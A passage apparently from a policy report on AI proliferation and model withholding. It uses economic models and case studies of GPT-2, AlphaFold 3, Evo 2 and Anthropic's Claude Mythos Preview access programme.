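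Other omissions make the formula understate the difficulty for the buyer. Pilz and colleagues stress that training with large amounts of computing power is a difficult engineering task that requires talented researchers. A ministry with $100 million and no experienced staff may fail where a laboratory would succeed for half the money. Skilled people are the scarce input for such a ministry, and the cost of hiring them does not fall 3-fold a year.

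Analysts may also be estimating the cost of the wrong system. *The LLM Mirage* (2026), a paper on controls over military AI, points to cheap unmanned weapons, often assembled from commercial parts and guided by fairly simple models, that can destroy tanks or air defences costing orders of magnitude more. An adversary with such weapons doesn't need a model that matches the best American one. The estimate of C should therefore be the cost of the cheapest system that could cause the harm, which can differ greatly from the cost of copying a leading general-purpose model.

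Restrictions also change what people choose to buy. RAND's *Buying Time Against AI Proliferation* (2026) models users who choose between channels that society can monitor and channels that it cannot, based on their relative cost. It examines when a policy steers users towards the monitored channels, when it does little, and when it makes proliferation worse. Suppose a small business pays $10,000 a year for a hosted model and would pay $15,000 to run an open-weight one itself (these numbers are invented). If identity checks and delays add the equivalent of $3,000 to the hosted service, it is still cheaper, but if they add $8,000, the business moves to its own machines, where no provider can see what its staff do with the model. Making the unmonitored channel more expensive would have the opposite effect.

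Actors may also respond by trying harder. In Commey's model, an actor shut out of a capability chooses how much effort to put into finding a substitute. Its chance of success per year has a baseline, b, that needs no special effort, plus a part that grows with effort, e. The actor's best choice satisfies

c × e = v × k / (b + k × e + r)²

where v is the value of access, k the productivity of effort, c how steeply the cost of effort rises, and r the rate at which the actor discounts the future. Closing an easy route lowers b, which raises the right-hand side, so the actor works harder on the routes that remain.

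If v, k and c are 1 and r is 0.1, a new restriction that cuts b from 0.5 to 0.2 raises effort from about 0.65 to 0.81. The average wait for a substitute lengthens from 10.5 months to 11.9, but it would have reached 14.2 if effort had stayed the same, so the actor's reaction cancels more than half of the added delay. In this model it can never cancel all of it, because an actor whose overall rate had fully recovered would have no reason to make the extra effort. In reality it might, because a state that builds laboratories and trains engineers in response to a restriction keeps them afterwards, and they make its next project faster. Commey's equation has no term for this kind of learning, which is the main concern of people who warn that withholding creates competitors.

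### Marginal risk as the regulator's test

Regulators usually have to decide about a particular model. NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), a report to President Biden, judges open-weight models by their marginal risk, which is the risk they add beyond that of existing alternatives such as closed or smaller models. This standard is meant to keep the government from regulating open models more strictly than alternatives that are about as dangerous.

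After reading 332 public comments, NTIA concluded that the evidence did not justify imposing restrictions at that time or ruling them out permanently. It advised the government to keep measuring how long open models take to match the abilities of leading closed ones. GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 later provided data on this lag. NTIA also recommended setting thresholds for action and being ready to restrict access if the risks grew.

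Acquisition costs make the test more definite. Publishing weights lowers the cost of a capability from the price of training a model to the price of running and adapting a finished one. Actors who could already pay the old price gain little, and those who cannot pay even the new price gain nothing, so the marginal risk comes from those who can afford the new price but not the old one. In the cruder version of Sytsma's model, a release that cuts the cost from $10 million to $100,000 raises the number of able buyers from 100 to 10,000. A regulator would need to know who the additional 9,900 are and what they want.

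A group that cannot reproduce a capability today may be able to do so easily next year. Commey measures what a release adds for each group at a chosen date as q × e^(−λt), where q is how useful the capability is to the group, λ is the rate at which the group finds substitutes on its own, t is the number of years, and e is the mathematical constant 2.718. Commey's baseline values of λ are 0.95 a year for sophisticated adversaries and 0.70 for ordinary defenders. After one year, a release adds 39 per cent of the capability's full usefulness for the adversaries and 50 per cent for the defenders. After two years, it adds 15 and 25 per cent. For opportunists with no other route, it adds 100 per cent at both dates.

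The rates are assumed, so the percentages only illustrate the method. To decide, a regulator would also have to multiply each group's gain by the harm or protection it would produce, and add an amount to reflect that nobody can recall the weights. There is even less evidence for those figures than for the rates.

The test also works poorly when companies release models one after another. If each new model adds 5 per cent to the danger of the last, a regulator who always compares it with the latest model on the market may approve every one. After ten releases the danger has risen by 63 per cent, though no single decision caused the whole increase. Comparing each model with those available on a fixed date would show the total, but would also hold the tenth developer responsible for what the first nine had done. NTIA recognises the related problem that evidence strong enough to justify a restriction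 may appear only after somebody has built or released a model with the dangerous ability.

### Sharing technology so that a rival does not race

A leader can give its rival a reason not to pursue a dangerous technology, instead of making the technology more expensive. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty did this by offering civilian nuclear technology to countries that renounced nuclear weapons. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022), a preliminary draft whose first author works at GovAI, models the same kind of bargain between two AI competitors.

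One of the two players, the leader, knows more than the other, the laggard. The game runs over many periods, and each player's knowledge carries over between periods. Research succeeds partly by chance, so neither player knows when the race will end. Ordinary advances benefit the player who makes them, but some turn out to harm both players when first deployed. The first player to reach a distant milestone, "transformative" AI, wins a prize, and the other suffers a loss. In every period, a player can also share some of what it has learned.

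Stafford and Trager find that a leader and a laggard can sometimes avoid a race by making a pact that needs no outside enforcement. The laggard gives up one kind of technology, and the leader shares other discoveries in return. Both save the cost of making the same discoveries twice, and the laggard receives technology the leader has already tested. If the leader stops sharing, the laggard can start racing again, better equipped because of what it has received.

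That threat explains why sharing can succeed where money fails. Shared knowledge keeps the laggard close enough that the leader still has a reason to satisfy it. Suppose the leader instead made yearly payments to a laggard that would have a 30 per cent chance of winning if it raced now, 10 per cent after a year out of the race, and none after two. The leader would pay well in the first year, less in the second and nothing in the third. The laggard can foresee this, so it refuses the deal and races while it still has a chance. A single large payment fails because the laggard could take the money and race anyway, and no court could make it stop.

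The size of the gap between the players therefore matters. If ordinary advances are worth little, a leader can persuade a distant laggard not to compete. If they are worth more and the final prize is large, the players avoid a race only when the laggard is close enough to force the leader to make a deal. Sometimes the gap must also not be too small, presumably because a laggard that is nearly level has too good a chance of winning. Restrictions that widen the gap may therefore leave the laggard too weak to obtain a deal but still determined to race. Against a close rival, however, restrictions could widen the gap enough to make a deal possible.

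The basic model assumes that each player sees everything the other does and that both agree on what counts as a unit of research. Stafford and Trager relax the first assumption and find that bargains can still hold when either side monitors the other imperfectly. They leave the measurement problem unsolved but suggest that the leader might hand over all its research up to a certain date, or disclose particular milestones on a schedule. Milestones would be easier to check, but the parties would have to choose them before knowing which discoveries would matter.

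Separating what the leader shares from what the laggard gives up may be even harder. Reactors and bombs are different machines, yet Fuhrmann found that peaceful nuclear help made weapons programmes more likely. A method that makes a model better at writing ordinary software may also make it better at writing cyberattacks. If every useful discovery brings the laggard closer to the forbidden technology, the leader either has nothing safe to share or cannot be confident that the laggard is keeping its promise.

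The draft's historical evidence is also open to question. Stafford and Trager note that about forty countries could build nuclear weapons and only nine have. They think civilian assistance helped persuade countries such as Egypt and Ukraine to go without them, though they acknowledge that alliances contributed too. But in 1945, British ministers approved a plutonium reactor a month after receiving a promise of full cooperation. A two-player model also leaves out any third country that joins the race after the first two have settled, and the companies that own most of the knowledge their governments would be giving away.

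Fear of a shared disaster might hold rivals back even if neither had any technology to offer. In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) adds accumulating risks from misuse, proliferation and loss of control to a model of the race between states, and finds that these risks could create conditions for cooperation on non-proliferation. This would require each government to believe that the danger applied to its own programme as well as its rival's.

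## GPT-2: a language model held back in 2019

On 14 February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could continue an opening passage with a page or more of fairly coherent text. It had 1.5 billion parameters, or weights, and OpenAI had trained it on 8 million web pages to predict the next word. OpenAI said in *Better language models and their implications* (2019) that it was withholding the full model, the training data and the training code. It published a technical paper and a version less than a tenth of the size.

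OpenAI feared that people would use the full model to write misleading news, impersonate others online, and automate spam, phishing and abusive posts. It also admitted that GPT-2 sometimes described fires burning under water and that, even on familiar topics, only about half its attempts were reasonable. The company called withholding the model an experiment and said it was not sure the decision was right. It acknowledged that some researchers could already reproduce the work, and hoped only to limit how many would do so at first and to give the field time to discuss the problem.

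### Nine months in four steps

In February OpenAI promised only to discuss its strategy again in six months. It adopted the term "staged release" in May, when it published the second version. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019), OpenAI's report on the process, gives the full sequence.

| Month in 2019 | Parameters | Published alongside the model |
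|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | Technical paper and code for generating text |
| May | 355 million | Sample texts from all four sizes, a simple detector, part of the training data |
| August | 774 million | First version of the report, a template contract for sharing models |
| November | 1.5 billion | A stronger detector and an updated report |

(OpenAI first gave the three smaller sizes as 117, 345 and 762 million, and many older accounts use those figures.)

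Other developers influenced the timing. In May OpenAI justified the second step partly by saying that many others could already train a similar model. By the last step, which Synced (2019) reported on 5 November, other developers had released larger models than GPT-2. The company said it had kept to its plan anyway, to give the field a test case of a complete staged release.

Four research groups, at Cornell, the Middlebury Institute, the University of Oregon and the University of Texas at Austin, studied the larger versions before their public release. The standard contract required partners to report every four weeks and to show OpenAI any paper 30 days before sending it to a publisher. OpenAI could block publication only on safety grounds.

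### Credibility, detection and misuse

At Cornell, Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain asked people to judge news stories that GPT-2 had written. In an early study, a person picked out the better samples, and OpenAI reported that 72 per cent of one group of readers found them credible, against 83 per cent for real *New York Times* articles. Kreps and McCain then showed unselected stories from each of the three larger versions to 200 readers. The average credibility scores out of 10 were 6.07 for the 355-million-parameter version, 6.72 for the 774-million version and 6.91 for the full model. The difference between the last two was not statistically significant. Many readers noticed mistakes and explained them away. Some suspected fake news, but none said that a machine had written the story. Every story began with the same sentence about a North Korean cargo ship, so the scores may not hold for other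 subjects.

OpenAI cited the small gain between the last two versions as a reason to release the full model. But the gain over the version it had published in May was more than four times as large.

Detection improved during the nine months. In May, OpenAI's simple detector correctly classified 88 per cent of texts when the smallest model had written the fakes and 74 per cent when the largest had, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The November detector reached about 95 per cent on the largest model. OpenAI thought that a system in use would need 99.9 per cent or more. A hypothetical example shows why. If machines wrote 100 of 10,000 posts, a detector that correctly classified 95 per cent of each kind would catch 95 machine-written posts but wrongly flag 495 human ones, so more than eight in ten of its flags would be wrong.

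The Middlebury researchers fine-tuned GPT-2 on four collections of extremist writing, and its output soon took on the vocabulary of each. An existing detector missed most of the generated texts but almost never flagged human writing, so the researchers argued that an account would deserve suspicion if even one or two per cent of its posts were flagged.

OpenAI looked for misuse of GPT-2 by monitoring public forums where people had organised disinformation and harassment. It found people discussing how to use the model for spam and phishing, but they showed little technical understanding, and it found no code or attacks. Solaiman and colleagues attributed the discussions to press coverage of the February announcement and found that the discussions had declined by mid-May. They cautioned that such monitoring would miss a skilled criminal group or a government, and said that several governments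 had experimented with the model.

### Three copies and what prompted them

The first model of GPT-2's size came from the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI in May, three months after GPT-2 was announced. Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues (2019), in *Defending Against Neural Fake News*, built Grover on GPT-2's architecture and trained it on 120 gigabytes of news. The largest version also had 1.5 billion parameters and took two weeks to train on 256 cores of Google's AI chips. It could write an article from a headline and the name of a publication. The team at first also withheld the largest version's weights, but let visitors to its website use the model. The blogger Jonathan Fly, in *Testing The Limits of Grover The Neural Fake News Detector*, compared this to a back door into the full-size GPT-2.

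Connor Leahy, an undergraduate in Munich, made the second copy that spring. In *Replicating GPT2–1.5B* he reports spending about 200 hours and €600–800 of his own money. Google lent him the TPUs for free under a research programme. In June he announced that he would publish the weights on 1 July unless someone gave him a convincing reason not to.

After talking with OpenAI staff and other researchers, he decided not to release his model. He had come to think that researchers should be able to delay a release over safety concerns without ridicule, even if the concerns proved mistaken. His model was also much worse than he had believed. *Addendum*, his later note, gives its perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, where lower is better. His model scored 43.79 on one standard test, compared with 18.67 for GPT-2, and 109.47 on another, where GPT-2 scored 8.63. He doubted that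 his model could write even as well as the smallest GPT-2, which anyone could already download, so withholding it probably changed little. He still thought that others might use it as a shortcut to something better.

The third copy was made public in August, after OpenAI had released the 774-million-parameter version. Aaron Gokaslan, Vanya Cohen and colleagues published the weights of a full-size model in *OpenGPT-2*. Gokaslan and Cohen were master's students at Brown University with no experience of language modelling. Google again provided the cloud computing, which they valued at about $50,000 for one training run. *OpenGPT-2* reported perplexity similar to the original's on most tests. Anyone could therefore download an equivalent model about six months after OpenAI announced GPT-2 and more than two months before it released its own full-size version.

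Only Gokaslan and Cohen, in the Brown post, gave the withholding as a motive. They wrote that they were replicating the model because OpenAI had not released it and they wanted to show how easily others could do the same. This kind of document was missing for DeepSeek R1 and the chip controls. But the restriction prompted only a small effort, a student project on borrowed computers that produced nothing OpenAI did not already have. Leahy's case looks similar, since he would have had little reason to spend 200 hours rebuilding a model he could download, but he also describes the project as a way to learn unfamiliar tools.

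The Grover team, by contrast, wanted a generator it could steer so that it could study fake news before it became common, and even people who had GPT-2 could not steer it in that way. The team credits OpenAI's release policy with drawing attention to machine-written disinformation, so the announcement may have influenced its choice of subject. Ordinary research interest probably explains most of the other efforts. OpenAI said in August that it had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and the chip company NVIDIA had trained a version with 8.3 billion parameters, far more than a substitute for the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 would have needed.

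All three teams depended on the published method. OpenAI's paper gave the architecture and explained how to collect the training pages from links on Reddit, a discussion site. It left out training details, and Leahy guessed some of them badly. Gokaslan and Cohen avoided most of that difficulty by starting from Grover's published code. Withholding know-how therefore slowed an inexperienced copier until another laboratory published an equivalent method.

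### Whether releasing a generator helps the defence

Zellers and colleagues argued that developers should publish strong generators because defenders need them. They trained several detectors on real news and 5,000 articles written by their own generator, Grover. The detector built from Grover told the two apart 92 per cent of the time, compared with 73 per cent for the best detector built from another model. Detection mattered because readers rated propaganda as more trustworthy after Grover had rewritten it (2.42 out of 3, up from 2.19).

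OpenAI's experiments supported only part of this argument. Its best detector used RoBERTa, a model that does not generate text but detected GPT-2's writing better than a GPT-2 of equal capacity did. Examples from the largest model mattered more, since a detector trained on the smallest GPT-2's output was 79 per cent accurate on the largest model's text, while one trained on the largest model's own output was 96 per cent accurate. But a developer can publish examples without the weights, as OpenAI had done in May when it released roughly 250,000 samples for each model and setting.

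The better argument for releasing weights concerns fine-tuning. An attacker who fine-tunes the model on extremist tracts or product reviews produces text unlike the published samples, and defenders cannot prepare by generating similar text unless they have the weights. The attacker also needs the weights to do this. Solaiman and colleagues accepted that release had defensive benefits but replied that it also enables the misuse, and that no detector is impenetrable.

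### The charge of hype and OpenAI's second thoughts

Many academics disliked the decision from the start. *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (Howard, 2019) described the reaction of language researchers as largely negative. These researchers said the model was nothing special and that OpenAI had withheld it to attract press coverage. In tweets collected by the technology news site Packt Hub, Anima Anandkumar accused the company of spreading fear and obstructing reproducible science, and Mark Riedl called the affair a "win-win-win" for OpenAI, saying it had done good work, made that work look more impressive by withholding it, and got to talk about saving the world.

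The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model* defended the company. It conceded that Photoshop had already made fakes possible, but argued that they had never been so easy to produce and that the public had never relied so much on social media. It also argued that research could continue sustainably only if developers considered how people might misuse what they released.

The evidence favors the critics who doubted that GPT-2 itself was dangerous. The 774-million-parameter version was public for months, and readers found its text almost as credible as the full model's, yet OpenAI saw no misuse. A gang with $50,000 could also have paid to replicate the full model. Lack of demand therefore probably protected the public more than lack of access did. The complaint about reproducibility is also fair, because Gokaslan and Cohen tried several times to ask OpenAI's researchers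 about missing details and got no answer. It is harder to establish whether the company wanted publicity, but it stated its doubts and admitted that others could copy the model, which a company exaggerating its product would be unlikely to do.

In OpenAI's own assessment, Solaiman and colleagues wrote that secrecy could not be the strategy once OpenAI had described the model and released a small version, because motivated actors could replicate the results. They expected staged release to affect mainly people with low or moderate skill. They also regretted how little laboratories tell one another, because before the announcement they had not known whether or how soon others would publish something similar.

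Jack Clark, who worked on the release and later co-founded the AI company Anthropic, reflected on it five years later. Willison (2024) quotes his view that imagined future risks of unknowable severity are a poor justification for present policy. Clark had supported government regulation of large training runs, and now warned that governments seldom give back powers once they have them. He still supported OpenAI's 2019 recommendation that governments monitor AI more systematically.

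GPT-2 is good evidence of how fast a published method spreads. It is much weaker evidence on whether a delay can prevent harm, because hardly anyone seems to have wanted to cause it and people could already write propaganda by hand. The technology has also advanced a lot since 2019. In 2024 the researcher Andrej Karpathy trained a copy of the smallest GPT-2 in 90 minutes for $20, according to Willison (2024). Claude Mythos Preview, the next prominent model that a developer withheld, is far more capable than GPT-2.

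### Staged release after GPT-2

Other developers adopted the practice within months. Hugging Face held back some of its models, and the start-up AI21 Labs limited its public text generator to the size that OpenAI and the Grover team had already released. In *Why We Released Grover*, Zellers (2019) suggested that reviewers might study the code of a small version of a model and vote on whether to publish the large one.

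*On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), a report from Stanford, proposed a neutral "staged release board" to choose who gets early access. Usually the developer chooses, and testers may worry about losing their place if their results are unflattering. OpenAI's contract, for example, limited the grounds for blocking a paper but let either side end the agreement with 30 days' notice.

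A staged release also requires the developer to secure what it has not yet released. In 2022 Stability AI offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service, intending to publish the weights later, but someone leaked them after 12 days. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023), which recounts the episode, estimates that substantial research into a model's social effects takes at least weeks and sometimes years.

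## AlphaFold 3 and Evo 2: withheld code and withheld data

Proteins are chains of amino acids that fold into shapes, and a protein's shape largely determines what it does. Finding one shape by experiment can take months or years. AlphaFold 2, which Google's AI laboratory DeepMind announced in 2020, predicts the shape from the amino acid sequence. DeepMind let anyone download AlphaFold 2, but it withheld the code and weights of AlphaFold 3 when it announced that model in May 2024. The Arc Institute, a non-profit research organisation in California, published the weights, code and training data of Evo 2, a model of DNA, but left a whole class of viruses out of the data.

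### What AlphaFold 3 predicts

*Accurate structure prediction of biomolecular interactions with AlphaFold 3* (Abramson, Adler and colleagues, 2024) describes a model that predicts how proteins fit together with DNA, RNA, ions and small molecules, which include most drugs. A user enters the sequence of each chain and the chemical structure of each small molecule. The program looks up related sequences, because parts of a protein that change together during evolution often touch each other. A neural network then estimates how each pair of components is arranged. A second network starts with randomly scattered atoms and moves them step by step into a predicted structure. The program also estimates the error in each part of its prediction.

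The team tested AlphaFold 3 on small molecules using PoseBusters, a set of 428 known structures. A prediction counted as correct if the molecule's atoms were, on average, less than 2 ångströms (ten-billionths of a metre) from their true positions. AlphaFold 3 did far better than Vina, a standard program for fitting drugs to proteins, even though Vina also received information from the solved structure.

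### A paper without code

*Nature* published the AlphaFold 3 paper on 8 May 2024 with detailed pseudocode, which describes the algorithms but cannot be run. The training data came from public databases, so outsiders had the method and the data but no working program or weights. DeepMind offered them a free server for non-commercial work, limited to ten predictions a day and a fixed list of small molecules, so a chemist could not use it to test a newly invented drug.

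More than 1,000 scientists signed a letter of protest to *Nature*. In *AlphaFold3 Transparency and Reproducibility*, Wankowicz, Beltrao and colleagues wrote that nobody could check the AlphaFold 3 paper's broad claims through such a server and that turning the pseudocode into working code would take months. One of them, Roland Dunbrack, had reviewed the paper for the journal and repeatedly asked for the code without getting it. According to Genetic Engineering & Biotechnology News, he also told the editors that publishing without code would be a mistake, and they did not show him the revised version.

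DeepMind raised the daily limit to 20 and promised to release the model for academic use within six months. Wankowicz and colleagues noted that the promise came after more than 500 people had signed the open letter. DeepMind kept the promise on 11 November 2024, and *Nature* recorded the release of the code in an *Addendum* to the paper later that month.

The Decoder's *Google DeepMind releases AlphaFold 3 for scientific use* (2024) reports that the weights are available only to non-commercial organisations such as universities, research institutes and government bodies. Researchers must apply to Google, which can refuse anyone, and they may not fine-tune the model or train a similar one on its outputs. By June 2026, Google DeepMind's *AlphaFold 3* page offered the code under the more permissive Apache 2.0 licence, which allows commercial use, but the conditions on the weights remained.

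### Safety and commercial reasons

When asked about the missing code, *Nature*'s editor-in-chief, Magdalena Skipper, told Retraction Watch that the journal considers many factors, including the implications for biosecurity, when it decides whether authors must publish code (*Nature earns ire over lack of code availability*, 2024).

DeepMind's own assessment makes that a weak explanation. In *Our approach to biosecurity for AlphaFold 3*, published on the day of the announcement, Griffin, Howard and colleagues (2024) concluded that the company could release the model safely and that the model did not materially raise the risk compared with other available prediction tools. DeepMind had consulted more than 50 experts while developing AlphaFold, in fields from virology to national security. Griffin and colleagues also noted that AlphaFold predicts the structure of molecules and does not design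 new ones. However, they were writing about a release through the server and did not separately assess what people might do with downloaded weights.

The commercial reason is better documented. Isomorphic Labs, a drug discovery company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet, developed AlphaFold 3 with DeepMind and had full access to it. Pushmeet Kohli, a DeepMind vice-president, told *Nature* that DeepMind had to balance access for scientists against Alphabet's wish to pursue commercial drug discovery through Isomorphic, a remark quoted in Understanding AI's *An unlikely ally for open-source protein-folding models*. The terms also suit a commercial purpose better than a protective one, since they exclude drug companies but let any approved university run the model on its own machines.

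DeepMind still used the launch to try out a safety measure. Griffin and colleagues announced a narrow trial of screening on the server, meant to inform safeguards for more powerful biology models. Such screening works only while users depend on the server.

### The independent versions

Other developers had comparable models available before DeepMind released its own weights. The table gives the main ones and their terms of use.

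| Model | Developer | First release | Terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelixFold3 | Baidu | August 2024 | Non-commercial |
| Chai-1 | Chai Discovery | September 2024 | Non-commercial download at first, later any use |
| Protenix | ByteDance | By November 2024 | Non-commercial at first, later any use |
| Boltz-1 | Researchers at MIT | November 2024 | Any use |
| Boltz-2 | The Boltz team | June 2025 | Any use |
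| OpenFold3-preview | OpenFold, an academic project | October 2025 | Any use |

A university laboratory that wanted to run a model on its own computers therefore waited less than four months for a substitute and six months for AlphaFold 3 itself. A drug company waited at most six and a half months, until Boltz-1 appeared, nine days after DeepMind's release.

New models have continued to appear. *IntFold* (2025) came out in July. In December, *SeedFold* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2025) described a ByteDance model, and the company's Protenix team issued new versions in February and April 2026.

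How closely the copies match AlphaFold 3 depends on the task. Chai Discovery reported that Chai-1 placed 77 per cent of the PoseBusters molecules correctly, compared with 76 per cent for AlphaFold 3, and Baidu described HelixFold3 as comparable on common types of molecule. Both companies were assessing their own products. *PoseX* (2025), a comparison of programs that fit drugs to proteins, describes Boltz-1's performance as competitive. But *Benchmarking open-source tools for in silico antiviral drug discovery* (2026) still rates AlphaFold 3 above the Boltz models at predicting protein structure, two years after the AlphaFold 3 paper. It finds the Boltz models more useful in other ways. For instance, Boltz-2 also estimates how strongly a drug binds to its target, which matters a great deal to drug companies.

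For many users, the terms have mattered more than a small difference in accuracy. *CONFIDE* (2025), a study of errors in predicted structures, used Boltz-1 because of the restrictions on AlphaFold 3. *Blitz* (2026) introduced faster versions of both AlphaFold 3 and Boltz-2. It plans to release the Boltz-2 weights but withholds those derived from AlphaFold 3, and users of that version must first get the original weights from Google.

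### Did the restrictions prompt the copies?

AlphaFold 2 gives some idea of what would have happened without the restrictions on AlphaFold 3. DeepMind published the model's weights but not its training code, and recreating the training data was expensive, so many groups fine-tuned the existing model instead of training a new one. After AlphaFold 3, at least six groups trained their own models. Understanding AI attributes an immediate demand for open versions to DeepMind's terms, and *Benchmarking open-source tools for in silico antiviral drug discovery* says the episode "spurred" the development of Boltz-1, but neither account comes from the people who built the models.

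The developers' statements are more mixed. The Boltz team set out to reproduce AlphaFold 3 and publish all the code, and used "democratizing" in the title of its paper. Mohammed AlQuraishi, the Columbia University biologist who co-founded OpenFold, told Genetic Engineering & Biotechnology News within weeks of the announcement that his group had begun to reproduce the model. He wanted researchers to be able to study how it worked and train new variants, possibly on private data, which required either the weights or a reproduction. Baidu, ByteDance and Chai Discovery had commercial reasons to build such a model whatever DeepMind did, although a rival's refusal to sell to drug companies would leave them more customers.

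AlQuraishi and his colleagues founded OpenFold in 2021, and drug companies agreed to support it in June 2022, almost two years before DeepMind withheld anything from AlphaFold 3. The new restrictions gave this existing coalition another reason to continue. According to Understanding AI, drug companies help to fund OpenFold because they do not want to depend on Google. By December 2025, the project had used about $17 million worth of donated computing, most of it to prepare training data. Split equally among 37 backers, that would be about $460,000 each, which Understanding AI considers cheaper than licensing a commercial model. The effort was far larger than the student projects that copied GPT-2.

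Limits on use probably encouraged more copying of AlphaFold 3 than the temporary secrecy did. From May 2024, academics knew that DeepMind planned to give them the weights within six months, so a laboratory that only wanted to run the model could have waited. Groups that kept building, especially those that continued after November, presumably wanted something DeepMind was not offering, such as commercial use, training code, permission to modify the model, or a better product of their own.

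AlphaFold 3 is therefore the best evidence so far that withholding a model can induce others to build one, but it does not show that the restrictions created the competition. By 2024 investors were putting a lot of money into AI for drug discovery, and Abramson and colleagues cite RoseTTAFold All-Atom, a general-purpose model that a university group developed at the same time. Without the restrictions, several of these teams would probably have adapted DeepMind's model instead of training their own from scratch, and some would have built a competitor anyway.

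The published method made all of this much easier, because nobody had to discover that a single network could handle so many kinds of molecule, or how to design it. Even so, OpenFold took 17 months to publish just a preview. AlQuraishi said that improving the model on one type of molecule often made it worse on another, and OpenFold had to generate about 100 times as much data as it had for AlphaFold 2, including tens of millions of predicted structures. If DeepMind had also kept the method secret, drug companies would have wanted an alternative just as much, but it would have cost more and taken longer to build. The case shows what happens when a company advertises a valuable capability, explains how it works and then refuses to sell it, but it is much weaker evidence about developers that publish nothing.

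### Why Evo 2 never saw human viruses

Evo 2 learned from DNA by predicting the next letter in long sequences, much as GPT-2 learned from English. It can write new sequences and estimate whether a mutation is likely to be harmful. According to the Arc Institute's *AI can now model and design the genetic code*, the training set contained more than 9.3 trillion letters from over 128,000 genomes. Training took several months on more than 2,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, according to Drug Discovery News.

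The developers left out viruses that infect eukaryotes, the organisms whose cells have a nucleus, including humans and other animals, plants and fungi. They wanted to publish the model without helping people design or alter viruses that cause human disease. They could not screen requests to downloaded copies, so they tried to keep the model from learning how to do this. Excluding such a broad category makes sense because many human viruses have close relatives in animals, and because an attack on crops or livestock could also do great harm.

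Viruses that infect bacteria stayed in the training data. Doctors hope to use them against infections that antibiotics no longer cure, so excluding all viruses would have done more harm to medicine. ScienceBlog reports that researchers made AI-designed viruses of this kind, and that 16 of them, about 5.6 per cent, worked against the target bacteria without harming unrelated strains.

The team then checked whether the exclusion had worked. The model performed poorly on the excluded viruses, and no better than chance on some tasks. Testers also tried to make it produce proteins from dangerous viruses and got nothing useful. These results are good evidence of how the published model performs for an ordinary user, but they do not show how it would perform after somebody had changed it.

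The exclusion also hinders defensive work. Predicting how a virus might mutate helps people design vaccines and track outbreaks, but a model trained without data on human viruses cannot make those predictions. Plant scientists lose a tool against crop diseases for the same reason. The developers accepted this loss so that they could release the rest of the model to everyone.

### How long the gap lasts

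Outside researchers have since found that further training can restore part of the ability Evo 2 lacks, as measured by predictions on a computer. This takes suitable data and experience in both machine learning and biology, but far less computing than the original training. Data exclusion therefore protects well against casual users but much less well against a skilled team.

Making a working virus takes much more than a model that scores better on a computer test. It also takes laboratory skills, equipment and materials, and many companies that make DNA to order screen what their customers request. Excluding the data is one barrier among several, and its value depends on how well the others work.

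Excluding data also restricts only the developers that choose to do it, such as the Arc Institute and EvolutionaryScale, an AI company that removed viral data from the training set of its protein model ESM3-open. Another developer could train on everything, and would have less to work out because the Arc Institute has published its code and most of the necessary data. No one appears to have announced a rival to Evo 2 to restore the viral data, so there is no sign of the reaction that followed AlphaFold 3. Evo 2's users got nearly everything they wanted, including commercial use, and had little reason to pay for a replacement.

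The managers of a scientific database could limit new and unusually hazardous results to vetted researchers. This would reach further than withholding data from one model, because it would affect every developer at once. Laboratory measurements are slow and expensive to produce, so for a time the restricted results might be scarce in the way that enriched uranium is. But scientists who prepare for epidemics rely on shared data, and a slow approval process could delay their work during an outbreak. The rule would also cover only new results, because nobody can take back data that laboratories have already downloaded.

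## Claude Mythos Preview: a model reserved for defenders

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, said it did not plan to make the model generally available, and opened it to about 50 organisations that run or maintain important software. Anthropic could choose who used the model because nobody could download it. It could not make the model safer by leaving out one class of training data, as the Arc Institute had done with Evo 2, because the general-purpose model's ability to break into computers came largely from its ability to program.

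### Why Anthropic kept the model back

A vulnerability is a flaw that an intruder can use, and an exploit is the code that takes advantage of it. According to Anthropic's launch announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had found thousands of previously unknown vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security, was 27 years old and let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. Another went unnoticed for 16 years in the video software FFmpeg, although automated tests had run the line of code containing it five million times. In Linux, which runs most of the world's servers, the model combined several flaws to go from ordinary user access to complete control of the machine. Developers had fixed all three problems before the announcement.

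Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) write in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* that Anthropic was less concerned by the model's ability to find vulnerabilities than by its ability to turn them into the components of an exploit and join these into a complete attack. Few people can do this, which had protected a great deal of flawed software. Anthropic expected other developers to reach the same level before long. It aimed only to delay access to this capability, so that the people responsible for widely used software could search their code for flaws first.

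Project Glasswing, the access programme, had eleven outside launch partners, among them Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations could also use the model to examine their own systems and open-source software. Anthropic promised up to $100 million worth of free use and gave $4 million to groups that secure open-source software. Once the free use ran out, participants would pay $25 per million tokens (fragments of text) sent to the model and $125 per million it produced. Partners agreed to share what they learned where they could, and Anthropic promised a public report within 90 days.

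On 2 June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more participants in over 15 countries, each of which had to meet security requirements first. Many came from industries that the first group had barely covered, such as power, water, healthcare and communications. Anthropic estimated that a major attack on most of them could affect more than 100 million people. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cited a *Financial Times* report that NATO and the European Union's cybersecurity agency had also received access. Anthropic declined to name the new participants (Bloomberg, *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups*, 2026), so outsiders could not check whether it had chosen well.

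### What the tests measured

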